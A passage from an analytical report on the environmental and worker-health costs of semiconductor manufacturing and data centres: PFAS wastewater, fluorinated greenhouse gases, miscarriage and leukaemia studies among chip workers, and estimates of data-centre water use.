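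Reverse osmosis forces the water through a membrane that holds back most dissolved substances, including short-chain PFAS. It leaves a salty concentrate that contains nearly all the PFAS. All three methods end in a solid or liquid waste that somebody has to burn or bury, and buried PFAS can still escape later if the landfill leaks.

Destroying the PFAS would solve that problem. Electrochemical oxidation passes a current through the concentrate to strip electrons from the molecules until they fall apart, and plasma treatment breaks them down with reactive particles. If destruction stops partway, it turns long PFAS into shorter ones that are harder to capture. *National Science Foundation (NSF) Workshop on Detection, Removal, and Safe Destruction* (Su, Westerhoff and Taylor, 2024) reports the participants' view that most of these methods are unproven on fab waste. The most promising approach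 is probably to shrink the volume with membranes or resin and then treat what is left in a destruction unit.

Participants at the same workshop said that a simple collection system had taken a year to design and another year to install, and that a complex one would take more than five years. Some fabs already collect the waste from their anti-reflection coatings separately, which keeps this concentrated waste out of the main drain. Building treatment into a new fab is cheaper than adding it later, so the cheapest time to do it is during the present wave of construction.

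Wang and You estimate that treating the whole electronics sector's wastewater would cost between $16.5 billion and $50 billion a year in 2035. With ion-exchange resin, the cost would be about 0.5% of the value of the electronics sold. Although this would be a large expense for a treatment plant, it would add little to the price of a laptop, which suggests that the main obstacles are engineering and the lack of any requirement to treat the wastewater.

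### Gases that warm the climate

Chip factories release much more fluorinated process gas into the air than PFAS into wastewater. Climate scientists compare gases by global warming potential, the warming that a kilogram causes over a century relative to a kilogram of CO2. The figures below are rounded from the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body.

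| Gas | Main use | Warming relative to CO2 | Lifetime in the air | Left after a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF3 | Chamber cleaning | 17,400 | 570 years | 84% |
| SF6 | Etching | 24,300 | About 1,000 years (older estimates say 3,200) | 90% |
| CF4 | Etching | 7,400 | 50,000 years | More than 99% |

A kilogram of NF3 that escapes through a fab's exhaust has the same warming effect as 17.4 tonnes of CO2. Running one Nvidia H100 non-stop for seven years emits about that much on a grid that produces 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. If a burner destroys 95% of the NF3 first, 50 grams escape, equivalent to 870 kilograms of CO2.

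Little NF3 leaves the machine, because a good plasma source splits nearly all of it. CF4 is stable, and much of it passes through an etching chamber intact. Burners that treat the exhaust can also create CF4 when fluorine in the exhaust reacts with carbon from natural gas, so a fab that counts only the NF3 it destroys will overstate what its burner achieves. Abatement also adds to the fab's electricity demand.

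### What 29 chipmakers report

Interface's *Direct Emissions in Semiconductor Manufacturing Are Increasing Again* (2026) compiles the direct emissions that 29 chipmakers published in their annual reports. Direct emissions are those from a company's own sites, excluding the power plants that supply it. Fluorinated gases account for 80% to 90% of the total. The companies' emissions rose from the equivalent of 15.4 million tonnes of CO2 in 2015 to 27.3 million in 2021, fell to 19.2 million in 2023 and then rose by 7% in 2024, to about 20.5 million.

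Samsung alone accounts for almost half of the drop after 2021. Its chip division's direct emissions fell from 7.34 million tonnes to 3.52 million in two years while its electricity use grew by a fifth, according to the *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, a website run by the think tank Interface. Lower production can't explain that, so better abatement probably explains much of the decrease. But Samsung left NF3 out of its totals until 2024, so any switch to NF3 from a gas it counted would have looked like a cut in emissions.

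A page of Interface's *Semiconductor Emission Explorer* puts the 29 companies' direct emissions in 2024 at nearly 64 million tonnes, more than three times the 2024 figure in Interface's analysis. The page does not explain the difference.

The higher number, 64 million tonnes, is almost certainly a mistake. Elsewhere on the site, Interface states that the three biggest memory makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, produced more than half of the 2024 total. Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix together reported about 8.2 million tonnes. If the total were 64 million, Micron would have to have emitted some 24 million, in a year when its emissions barely changed. If the total were 20.5 million, Micron would need to have emitted only a little over 2 million. The industry's own estimate also supports the lower total. *Transparency, Ambition, and Collaboration* (2023), by the trade association SEMI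 and the consultancy BCG, attributes about 100 million tonnes to global chip manufacturing in 2021, of which roughly 30% was direct. The lower total also fits the earlier edition of the dataset, in Semenova's *Semiconductor Emission Explorer* (2025), which has almost the same values for 2021 and 2023.

The 29 companies have about three-quarters of the world's chipmaking capacity, so the whole industry's direct emissions were probably near 27 million tonnes in 2024. That is about 0.05% of the greenhouse gases that people emit each year.

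### Is memory for AI behind the rise?

Interface hypothesizes that high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory beside the processor on an AI card, contributed to the 2024 rise. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory chips and running connections down through the stack. This takes deep, narrow etching and frequent cleaning, both of which use fluorinated gas. HBM also takes up more factory space than ordinary memory. Micron says that making one bit of HBM means giving up three bits of ordinary memory.

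Among the three memory makers, those with larger shares of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market in 2024 had larger increases in direct emissions. SK Hynix had 51% of the market, and its emissions rose from 2.3 million to 3.7 million tonnes. Samsung had 40% and reported a rise of about a million tonnes. Micron had 9%, and its emissions stayed flat.

However, *Samsung Electronic's response to greenhouse gas emission allegations* (2026) attributes that rise to changes in how the company counts emissions. Samsung says that in 2024 it adopted newer warming values and began to count NF3, and that its emissions would have fallen under the old rules. The response includes no recalculation that an outsider could check, but Interface also notes that Samsung first reported NF3 in 2024. Without Samsung's increase, the rise for the whole group would be about 2% instead of 7%.

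That leaves SK Hynix, whose increase of 1.4 million tonnes is as large as the net rise for all 29 companies. HBM can hardly explain this increase alone. HBM, a type of DRAM, made up only about 5% of the world's DRAM and, based on Interface's market shares, roughly 7% of SK Hynix's. Even if each bit of HBM takes three times the factory capacity, HBM would account for less than a fifth of the capacity SK Hynix used for DRAM, while the company's direct emissions rose by 60%. Some of the rise must be recovery, because memory makers had cut production during a slump in 2023. Interface concludes that conventional memory was the main driver in 2024, although AI data centres buy a lot of that too.

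The 2024 data are weak evidence for the hypothesis, but its mechanism is sound, and data from the next few years will provide a proper test. Micron expects the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow from $16 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2028. Interface thinks finding substitutes for the etching gases could take a decade or longer, which leaves abatement as the main way to hold emissions down. Samsung says its new fabs open with a central system for destroying process gases, and that it is adding such systems to its older ones. It also says its chip division's total emissions, including those from its electricity, fell in 2025 despite the expansion.

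### Which releases can anyone undo?

Acids and ammonia do local damage that mostly ends when the discharge stops. Water dilutes and neutralises them, and a river can recover within months or a few years. Sunlight breaks down most solvent vapour in the air within weeks. Solvent in groundwater is much harder to remove, as it has been in Silicon Valley, but a clean-up can succeed with enough time and money.

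A water company can filter PFAS out of drinking water for as long as it keeps paying for filters, but nobody can filter a river, its mud or the sea it runs into. Ultrashort PFAS are the hardest to remove because they move freely with water and pass through carbon filters, and no known natural process removes them quickly. The amounts from chip fabs look small beside those from other industries, and all electronics make up about 1% of the European PFAS market, according to the industry's statement. But the chemicals build up, so a later ban would only stop the total from growing.

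The process gases do planetary harm for the same reason. They mix through the whole atmosphere at a few parts per trillion or tens of parts per trillion, too thinly for any machine to collect. Interface counts the switch from SF6 to NF3 as progress because NF3 doesn't last as long. The switch is progress over a thousand years, but it makes little difference to anyone alive today because most of either gas will still be in the air a century from now.

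CF4 emissions are the least reversible of the three because the gas lasts for 50,000 years. Its warming figure is the lowest, but that figure covers only the first hundred years. CF4 is also the hardest of the three for a burner to destroy, because all four of its bonds are strong carbon-fluorine bonds. A unit that removes 95% of the NF3 may therefore let through much more than 5% of the CF4.

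## Has chip work made workers ill?

Workers in a fab usually breathe its chemicals at much higher concentrations than the neighbours do. Employers also record who worked where and for how long, and no such records exist for the fish in a river. Workers' health is therefore some of the best evidence of what these chemicals do to living things. If years of heavy exposure did workers no harm, people downwind would have less to fear. But infants and wildlife may be more sensitive than healthy adults, and PFAS can build up in a river for longer than a person's working life.

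Harm to workers is a borderline case of an externality. Workers are party to the business, and their wages could in principle include extra pay for danger. But a woman who doesn't know that a solvent threatens her pregnancy can't ask for more money to handle it.

A clean room protects the chips rather than the workers. Bailar and LaDou (2009), long-standing critics of the industry, point out in *Occupational cancer and reproductive outcomes in the semiconductor industry* that the filters remove dust but the fans recirculate the air along with its vapours.

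### Miscarriages in American fabs

Researchers studied miscarriage among chip workers before they studied cancer because the industry was young and employed many women in their twenties and thirties. A miscarriage caused by an exposure happens within weeks, while many cancers take decades to appear.

The first warning came from a Massachusetts plant of the computer maker Digital Equipment, where Pastides and colleagues interviewed workers for a study published in 1988. Miscarriages ended 31.3% of pregnancies among women in photolithography and 38.9% among women in diffusion, a set of jobs that included etching, compared with 17.8% among women outside production. The study covered only 34 pregnancies in production jobs, of which 12 ended in miscarriage, about six more than expected from the rate outside production. Those extra cases were enough to justify a bigger study but too few to settle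 whether the work caused miscarriages.

IBM then hired Johns Hopkins University to study two of its plants, in New York and Vermont. Researchers interviewed 1,963 women about 1,174 pregnancies since 1980. Clean-room workers had 1.4 times the odds of miscarriage of other employees, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.9. The interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and it just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Only a quarter of the former employees took part, so the sample may not have been representative. The team also followed 148 women over time, recorded 92 conceptions and found a similar ratio of 1.3 (0.9 to 2.0).

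The largest of the three was the Semiconductor Health Study, which covered 14 companies that employed about a fifth of the industry's American workforce. *Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work* (Schenker, Gold and colleagues, 1995) describes two investigations of miscarriage. In the historical one, interviewers screened 6,088 women and asked 904 of them in detail about a pregnancy between 1986 and 1989, then checked reported miscarriages against medical records. Fab workers miscarried in 14.1% of pregnancies and other employees in 10.4%, a difference of about one miscarriage for every 27 pregnancies. After adjustment for age, smoking and other factors, fab workers' risk was 1.43 times that of other employees (0.95 to 2.09).

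In the prospective study, about 400 women gave daily urine samples, so the results did not depend on memory. Laboratory staff who did not know the women's jobs tested the samples for pregnancy hormones. The tests detected losses too early for the women to have noticed, which is why the loss rates look alarming: 63% in the fab and 46% elsewhere. The adjusted ratio was 1.25 (0.63 to 1.76), based on only 53 conceptions.

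None of the four adjusted results from IBM and the 14 companies is statistically significant alone, but they agree closely. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise results, gives a ratio of about 1.36, with a narrower interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.7. This estimate is rough because it mixes two slightly different measures of risk and can't remove any bias that all four results share.

The better evidence is that miscarriage risk rose with exposure to photoresist chemicals. The photoresist of the time contained solvents called ethylene glycol ethers. In the historical group, women with any exposure to the photoresist chemicals had 1.35 times the normal risk, and women in the higher exposure categories had 2.18 times. Of the 33 women with the heaviest exposure to three of the solvents, 10 miscarried. Fab workers who handled neither photoresist chemicals nor the fluoride mixture used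 in etching had about the same risk as people outside the fab (a ratio of 0.98), so the clean room itself was probably not the cause. IBM's study found the same pattern, with ratios of 1.3 for lighter exposure to the ethers and 2.3 for heavier exposure.

Animal experiments had already shown that these ethers kill embryos in several species. Schenker and colleagues concluded that they probably caused miscarriages among fab workers too.

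Women who remembered extreme stress at work also had about double the risk of miscarriage, but a woman who has lost a pregnancy may recall that period as more stressful than it was. Adjusting for stress hardly changed the results for the solvents. Fluoride was linked to a higher risk in the historical study but not in the smaller prospective one. *Employment in electronics manufacturing and risk of spontaneous abortion* (1993), a study in Silicon Valley's home county, found no excess risk, with an odds ratio of 0.94 (0.58 to 1.5), but it covered all electronics work and included only 52 women from chipmaking.

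The industry's trade association paid for most of the 14-company study, which cost $3.8 million according to UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips*, and set up an independent panel of scientists to advise on it. The industry deserves some credit for funding a study whose result was unwelcome, and that funding makes the finding more believable.

### New solvents and new countries

Chipmakers replaced the ethylene glycol ethers mainly with propylene glycol ethers. The two groups are chemically similar, but the body breaks propylene glycol ethers down into less harmful products, and they harm animal pregnancies only at much higher doses. The 14-company study found no increase in risk with greater exposure to them. The evidence suggests this was one of the industry's better substitutions.

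Nobody repeated the American studies to check whether miscarriages had fallen. Bailar and LaDou accuse the industry of stonewalling researchers who asked it to repeat the work. Meanwhile production was moving to Asia, and they argue that older equipment often went with it, to countries with weaker health rules and no good registers of cancer or miscarriage.

The ethers were still in use in Taiwan. *Semiconductor Industry Health Study in Taiwan* (Chen, 2012) reported that women with likely exposure took longer to become pregnant than unexposed women and had four to five times their odds of an unusually long menstrual cycle. Fathers who had worked in chipmaking before conception may have been more likely to have children with heart defects, but there was no convincing evidence of worse birth outcomes among the mothers.

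The most informative later data come from South Korea. *The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry* (2017) covered 4,037 pregnancies. For pregnancies up to 2008, the odds of miscarriage were 2.21 times as high for women who packaged chips as for clerical staff (confidence interval 1.01 to 4.81). For pregnancies from 2009 onwards, the odds ratio was 1.05 for women who packaged chips and 1.01 for fab workers. The American chip industry's trade association cites the later figures as evidence that the problem has gone.

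The gap between fab workers and clerical staff closed only because the miscarriage rate rose faster among clerical staff, from 5.8% in the early period to 14.6% in the later one, than among fab workers, from 9.4% to 14.4%. Only eight clerical workers reported a miscarriage in the early period, which is too few for a firm comparison. Women probably forget or leave out older miscarriages, so the early rates are likely too low in both groups. The study doesn't show either that fabs used to be dangerous or that they became safe.

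Insurance claims don't depend on workers' memories the way interviews do. *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2015) used national claims from 2008 to 2012 and found more miscarriages among microelectronics workers than in its comparison groups, which included bank employees. Microelectronics is a wider category than chipmaking, and the claims don't record what each worker handled. Still, the data overlap the years in which the interview study found nothing.

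### What the cancer studies found

Most cancer studies report a standardised mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths among the workers divided by the number expected from the death rates of people of the same age and sex in the general population. A ratio of 1 means the workers died at the expected rate.

The industry relies most on a 2010 study that it commissioned from Boice and colleagues at Vanderbilt University. They traced 100,081 people who had worked for two American chip companies between 1968 and 2002, including 37,225 who worked in fabs. The fab workers had a cancer ratio of 0.74 and the others 0.72. Clean-room staff with ten or more years of work had a similar ratio of 0.79, according to a summary of the study by ECHA, the European Union's chemicals agency.

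*Semiconductor Work, Leukemia, and Cancer Risk* (2022) pooled nine studies from three continents. In the three or four that compared fab workers with colleagues outside the fab, the leukaemia ratio was 1.02 (0.74 to 1.41) and the ratio for all cancers was 1.00. The review rated seven of the nine studies as low quality. Its funding came from a commission that Samsung finances under a settlement with sick workers and their families.

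Two Korean studies, by contrast, suggest a link between chip work and illness. One, a ten-year study published by the country's workplace safety agency in 2019, included Samsung and SK Hynix plants. Clarke, in *Korea's chip industry has exposed women to leukemia risk*, reports that female chip workers were 1.19 times as likely as the general public to get leukaemia and 1.71 times as likely to die of it. Compared with employees in general, the figures were 1.55 and 2.3.

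*Lymphohematopoietic cancer mortality among Korean semiconductor manufacturing workers* (2023) followed 65,782 employees of an unnamed company through 2015. Men had no excess of blood cancers. Women who operated the machines had 2.92 times the expected number of leukaemia deaths (confidence interval 1.26 to 5.76).

| Study | People in the comparison | Compared with | Leukaemia ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
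| Vanderbilt, 2010 | 100,081 US chip workers | General public | 0.77 (deaths) |
| Pooled review, 2022 | Fab workers in three or four studies | Colleagues outside the fab | 1.02 |
| Korean safety agency, 2019 | Female chip workers | General public | 1.71 (deaths) |
| Korean company, 2023 | 19,921 female machine operators | General public | 2.92 (deaths) |

The 2.92 ratio is based on eight deaths, where national rates predicted about 2.7. The Korean study also reports a ratio of 14.5 for operators who started before 2005. That is hard to believe because it implies that only half a death was expected among the earlier starters and more than two among the later ones, although each earlier starter had been at risk for longer. Earlier starters may still have had a higher risk, since older production lines exposed people more.

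Studies of IBM workers show that the answer can depend on the method. During a lawsuit, lawyers for workers with cancer obtained the company's files on 31,941 employees who had died. The resulting paper, *Mortality among US employees of a large computer manufacturing company*, had no figures on living employees, so it could compare only the share of deaths due to each cause. Cancer caused 7,697 deaths among the men, about 7% more than that method predicted, and about 15% more than predicted among the women. Researchers hired by IBM studied all workers, living and dead, from its chip and disk-drive plants and found cancer deaths 22% below the national rate.

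Both results can be true. IBM employees had lower death rates than other Americans from nearly every cause, and if their rate was further below the national rate for heart disease than for cancer, cancer makes up a larger share of their deaths.

### Why a real risk could stay hidden

Employed people are healthier than the general public because companies seldom hire people who are seriously ill, and workers who become ill tend to leave. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect, and it is very strong in chipmaking. The Vanderbilt group had 35 deaths from leukaemia, about 24% fewer than the 46 or so that the national rate predicted. But it had 2,629 deaths from all other causes, about 47% fewer than the predicted 4,915.

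Hwang, Park and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of meta-analysis results with and without adjustment*, corrected for this by dividing one ratio by the other. This gives a leukaemia ratio of about 1.4 for the Vanderbilt group. Across six studies, the correction raised the ratio for leukaemia from 0.88 to 1.88 and the ratio for all cancers from 0.70 to 1.38.

The correction probably goes too far, because it assumes that being fit enough to get a job protects against cancer as much as against everything else. An employer can notice heart trouble or alcoholism in an applicant of 25, but not a leukaemia that will appear at 40. If the healthy worker effect is weaker for cancer, dividing by 0.53 makes the cancer figure too high. The same flaw affects the comparison of shares at IBM. The true figure for leukaemia probably lies between the raw and corrected figures, a range that includes both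 no effect and a substantial one.

Comparing fab workers with colleagues avoids most of this, because the company hired both groups. The ratio of 1.02 in the 2022 review is therefore the strongest evidence on the industry's side. But the colleagues were sometimes assembly workers, who also handle chemicals. If both groups face the same hazard, the ratio will be close to 1 however large the hazard is.

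Poor exposure records also make a risk harder to detect. Few of the studies measured what workers breathed, so researchers used job titles instead. If a fifth of a plant's workers face a doubled risk and the rest face no added risk, the ratio for the whole plant is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.2. If the healthy worker effect lowers that by a quarter, the study reports 0.9, and the plant looks safer than the general population. The 2023 Korean data show something like this dilution, with a ratio for all blood cancers of 2.59 among female operators and 1.71 among all women at the company.

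At least one company, IBM, had better records. Bailar and LaDou quote IBM's own researchers, who wrote that the company had kept its old air measurements and chemical inventories and that a later study could use them. The researchers did not use these records in their own study.

The third difficulty is that leukaemia is rare in young people. The female operators in the 2023 study were observed for a combined 267,371 years, and the analysts expected only 2.7 leukaemia deaths in that time. A ratio above 1 would be statistically significant only if at least seven of them died of leukaemia.

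If the work really did double the risk, the expected number of deaths would be about 5.5, and the count would reach the seven needed to detect the increase only about 31% of the time. A study of nearly 20,000 women over 13 years would therefore miss a true doubling about seven times in ten. A study of a smaller plant would have almost no chance of detecting it, because among 5,000 operators followed for 15 years, a doubled risk would mean 1.5 expected deaths instead of 0.8.

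By the same arithmetic, small studies that find a significant excess can overstate it. In the example, at least seven deaths are needed for significance, which is 2.6 times the 2.7 expected. Any significant ratio from a study of that size is therefore at least 2.6, even if the true ratio is 2. The 2.92 is probably an overestimate for this reason, though a real excess in those women is still more likely than not, given that the safety agency's separate study also found one. The two studies may share some workers, which would make them less independent.

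### Samsung, RCA and the meaning of compensation

Hwang Yu-mi worked in a Samsung fab for 18 months, according to *Challenges and issues of cancer risk on workers in the semiconductor industry* (Park, 2019). She developed leukaemia and died in 2007, aged 22. Her father alleged that chemicals at the plant had caused her illness, and he helped start a campaign group, Banolim, known in English as SHARPS. Korea's public insurer for workplace injuries rejected the family's claim. A court in Seoul overturned that decision in 2011, and an appeal court agreed in 2014, reasoning that she had probably been exposed to substances that cause leukaemia.

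Many more claims followed. The dispute with Samsung ended in November 2018, when the company and the campaigners accepted a mediation committee's terms. Samsung apologised for not managing the risks well enough and agreed to pay up to 150 million won (then about $130,000) per person. Anyone who had worked on its chip or display lines for at least a year since 1984 and had one of the listed diseases could apply, without having to show which chemical had made them ill.

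The case in Taiwan concerned RCA, an American electronics company that made television parts and circuit boards in Taoyuan from 1970 to 1992. After the plant closed, investigators found TCE and similar solvents in the groundwater under it. Former workers alleged that they had handled the solvents without protection and had drunk them in the well water that the company supplied to its canteen and dormitories. They sued in 2004. A Taipei court awarded several hundred of them NT$564 million (about $18 million) in 2015. In 2018 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the awards to 262 people and sent the other claims back to a lower court. The courts also held later owners of the business liable, including General Electric. Because the plant was not a modern chip fab, the case is better evidence about solvents than about chipmaking today.

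Neither outcome proves that the work caused the illnesses, because courts and insurers have to decide who should bear a loss when the evidence is incomplete. In a 2017 case about a display worker with multiple sclerosis, Korea's Supreme Court held that a judge may infer a link without firm scientific proof and may count an employer's refusal to disclose its chemicals in the worker's favour. That seems reasonable, since a company could otherwise win by keeping poor records. But it means that a lack of data can help a claim succeed, whereas in science it weakens the case for a link.

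If work raises the risk of a disease by half, two of every three exposed people who get it would have had it anyway. No test can identify the third person, whose case the work caused. A court that requires better-than-even odds would award compensation to none of them, and an insurer that pays all three would compensate two people whom the work did not harm. The work is more likely than not to have caused a given case only if it more than doubles the risk.

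After the ten-year study, the Korean insurer said that it "could not exactly determine hazardous materials or their exposure levels", but that working conditions had contributed to workers' illnesses, according to GoodElectronics' *Government admits relatedness of fatalities and illnesses in South Korean semiconductor industry*. This careful official judgement goes beyond what the statistics alone can establish.

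### Exposure limits and the people who open the machines

Chipmakers often respond to health questions by citing exposure limits, the highest concentrations that regulators or expert bodies accept in workplace air. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The U.S. Semiconductor Industry's Environment, Health, and Safety Practices* (2024) reports that over 98% of 60,000 air readings were below the strictest limits at the time. It also describes sealed, automated machines. The industry's equipment guideline allows these machines to release no more than 1% of the limit into the room during normal operation and 25% during breakdowns and maintenance.

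These are big improvements on a worker pouring solvent by hand, but they are reassuring only if the exposure limit is low enough to protect workers. In the 14-company study, measured solvent levels were usually below 10% to 15% of the limit, yet the women with the most exposure still miscarried more often. One likely reason is that glycol ethers pass easily through skin and some gloves, so air samples miss much of the dose.

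Another reason is that the limits were too high. The American legal limits for the two main ethers date from around 1970 and are 25 and 200 parts per million, while the government's research institute for workplace safety recommends 0.1 and 0.5. Regulators proposed making the lower figures law in 1993 but dropped the plan ten years later because industry had largely stopped using the ethers, so the old limits still stand. A worker exposed to 1 per cent of the 200 limit would breathe 2 parts per million, four times the recommended level. The legal workplace limit for TCE is 100 parts per million. In 2024 the EPA set a limit of 0.2 as a condition for the remaining users, but it has since suspended that condition.

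How safe chip plants appear also depends on which harms are counted. The trade association gives a 2022 rate of 1.1 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers, about a third of the rate for all manufacturing. For poisonings alone, Bailar and LaDou cite 2003 rates of 6 per 10,000 workers in chipmaking and 0.5 in all manufacturing. Chip plants have few falls and crushed hands, so their total rate can be low even when their rate of chemical illness is high.

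Automation has also changed who is at risk. Robots now carry the wafers in the newest fabs, and the people closest to the chemicals are those who open the machines to clean and repair them. Many of them work for subcontractors. Kim Tae-jin maintained wafer-polishing machines at Samsung's Hwaseong site for 15 years and died of blood cancer in August 2026, aged 46. His family applied for compensation in November. Campaigners say that Kim usually wore an ordinary mask instead of a respirator, and that waste slurry splashed his face and soaked through his suit to the skin, according to the Korean reporter 최 (2026) in *"아들에게 '빨리 낫고 제주도 가자' 약속했는데"…삼성 반도체 노동자 유족, 산재신청*. The American association says that no chemically intensive maintenance leads to skin contact. It is describing American practice, and the Korean allegations are untested, but if they are true, its claim doesn't hold for the industry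 everywhere.

Banolim counts at least 12 blood cancers at Hwaseong, seven of them fatal. Whether that is more than expected depends on how many people have worked there. At national death rates, the whole workforce in the 2023 study would have about 2.3 deaths from blood cancer per 100,000 workers a year. With no added risk, about seven deaths would be expected among 20,000 people over 15 years. However, Banolim knows only of the cases that families have reported, and nine of the 12 people worked on just three production lines, which presumably had far fewer workers. But choosing those lines after seeing where the cases occurred makes the cluster look stronger than it is, as may have happened with the birth defects in Los Paseos.

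Other cases are pending. In October 2026, SK Hynix workers with cancer and relatives of others who had died filed a joint claim for workers' compensation (최, 2026, *"혈액암·유방암·뇌종양"…SK하이닉스 반도체 노동자, 집단 산재신청*). In June 2026, fluorine gas leaks led the labour ministry to inspect 25 chipmakers, including SK Hynix (Chen, 2026, *SK Hynix fluorine leaks trigger safety inspections at 25 South Korean chip plants*). SK Hynix makes the stacked memory that goes into AI cards.

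Past claims are consistent with the view that older fabs were more harmful. *Occupational Characteristics of Semiconductor Workers with Cancer and Rare Diseases* (2019) found that claims were concentrated among people who had worked before 2005, on smaller wafers and less automated lines. But cancers take years to develop and claims take longer, so a list compiled in the 2010s would over-represent workers from older lines even if newer ones were just as harmful.

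The newest large study of chip workers appears to be the Korean one from 2023, which stopped counting deaths in 2015, before the AI boom. The missing data on subcontractors' workers is an even bigger gap. A British study of a Scottish chip plant left out contract cleaners, who had worked in some of the most exposed areas. The 2023 study used the company's own personnel records, which would not have included a subcontractor's employee like Kim.

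## How much water does the build-out take, and from where?

Fabs, data centres and power plants all take water that others in the same river basin could use. Fabs rinse wafers with it, data centres evaporate it to cool servers, and power plants evaporate far more to shed waste heat. Published totals for data centres differ more than twentyfold, partly because analysts count different stages and disagree about how to count them.

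### Taking water and using it up

Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, lake or aquifer. Consumption is the part that doesn't return, usually because it evaporates. According to *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, some power plants withdraw more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour generated, while thermal plants consume less than 5. The plants that withdraw the most pump river water past their condensers once and return nearly all of it, several degrees warmer.

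Evaporated water falls again as rain, but usually somewhere else, so consumption can dry out a river basin. The loss does not build up in the environment the way CO2 or PFAS does.

### How a data centre evaporates water

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. In a common design, air or liquid carries the heat from the chips to a loop of chilled water. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat to a second loop of water that runs to an outdoor cooling tower. The tower sprays the warm water down through rising air, and the part that evaporates carries the heat away.

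Evaporating a litre of water takes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a cooling tower evaporates roughly 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour of heat it removes. Servers that draw 100 megawatts all year use 876 million kilowatt-hours, and cooling them this way would evaporate about 1.3 billion litres. Actual water use varies widely by design. In the studies Masanet reviewed, the assumed American averages for 2030 range from 0.22 to 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing.

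Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators have to drain off some of the water before the minerals clog the cooling tower. If a tower takes in four litres and evaporates three, the litre it discharges has four times the original concentration of minerals and also contains the chemicals that keep the system clean.

Companies often describe new sites as "closed-loop", but this is reassuring only if the outdoor part of the cooling system is closed. A closed loop through the servers can pass its heat to a tower that evaporates as much water as before. If the outdoor loop is also closed, and fans blow air over it with no spray, the site needs little more water than its first filling. Masanet estimates that first filling at 0.5 to 1.5 million litres for a 100-megawatt data centre, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

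### The water behind the electricity

Coal and nuclear plants boil water to drive turbines, then cool the steam. A coal plant turns about 40% of its heat into electricity and sheds most of the rest through its cooling system, which consumes around 2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour if it uses cooling towers. Efficient gas plants consume less than half as much, and wind turbines and solar panels need almost none.

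Hydropower's water use is much harder to count. Water evaporates from reservoirs, but some evaporated from the land before the dam, and many reservoirs also serve farms, flood control and boating. An analyst can attribute all the evaporation to electricity, or subtract what the land lost before the dam and divide the rest among the reservoir's uses. Masanet gives an American example in which the first method yields 84 litres per kilowatt-hour and the second 4.32. Of the studies that included water for electricity, 85% did not explain how they had treated reservoirs.

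### The United Nations University's 9.3 trillion litres

The best-known estimate, from the United Nations University's water institute, is that the water footprint of data centres will grow from 4.5 trillion litres in 2025 to about 9.32 trillion in 2030 (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, June 2026).

Aczel and colleagues got 9.32 trillion litres by multiplying a projection of data centres' electricity use in 2030, 945 billion kilowatt-hours, by a world average for the water used to generate each kilowatt-hour, which works out at about 9.9 litres. The total therefore covers only water for making electricity, and leaves out the water used by data centres' cooling towers and by chip factories.

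The footprint also covers every data centre, including those used for email, banking and video streaming. Aczel and colleagues put AI's share of data-centre electricity at about 20% in 2025 and assume 40% in 2030, which would make AI's part of the footprint 3.7 trillion litres. Much of the publicity left out this distinction. The subheading of the university's own press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), attributes the whole amount to "AI's water use".

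The average of 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour is high for any source except hydropower and bioenergy, which needs water for its crops. If hydropower supplies 14% of the world's electricity, about its real share, and everything else averages 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, the 2030 total would be about 2.2 trillion litres with Masanet's low figure for reservoirs and about 12.7 trillion with the high one. This almost sixfold difference comes from the choice of accounting rule, and the amount of water in rivers is the same either way.

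A world average also fits data centres badly. Nearly half of them are in the United States, where Aczel and colleagues' figures put the water footprint of electricity at least 43% below the average. If 45% of their electricity came from there, the total would drop by about a fifth. An existing reservoir also loses the same amount of water whether or not a new data centre connects to the grid. The added demand uses extra water only if meeting it requires burning more fuel or building another dam.

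Masanet scored each of the 31 studies on 22 counts and gave this one the lowest of three marks on 18 of them. The study's more useful finding, which doesn't depend on the total, is that low-carbon electricity can have a large water footprint. In Brazil, for example, hydropower keeps emissions 77% below the world average but nearly triples the water footprint. This is a reason not to judge a site by carbon alone, but a much weaker argument against wind and solar power.

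Estimates of the water used for on-site cooling are far smaller. The research firm Rystad Energy expects this cooling to consume 644 billion litres worldwide in 2030, up from 222 billion in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030*. Water-saving measures could hold the 2030 figure to between 388 and 543 billion litres. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) gives 60 to 110 billion gallons for the United States.

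| Source of estimate for 2030 | What it counts | Trillion litres |
|---|---|---|
| Aczel and colleagues | Electricity for all data centres, worldwide | 9.3 |
| Aczel and colleagues | Electricity for AI only, worldwide | 3.7 |
| Rystad Energy, in Down To Earth | On-site cooling, worldwide | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| Water Foundation | On-site cooling, United States | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Extremes that Masanet combined | Electricity and cooling, United States | 0.4 to 9.7 |

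The range in the last row combines the lowest and highest assumptions in published studies. Its upper end, for one country, is larger than the United Nations University's figure for the whole world, although both count almost the same kinds of water use.

### A small share of the world's water

The 9.3 trillion litres equals 9.3 cubic kilometres, or roughly 0.2% of the approximately 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people withdraw each year, mostly for farming. This compares consumption with withdrawals, which understates the data centres' share. If about half of the water withdrawn worldwide evaporates, their share of consumption is nearer 0.5%. By either measure, data centres are a minor user of water worldwide, even on a generous count.

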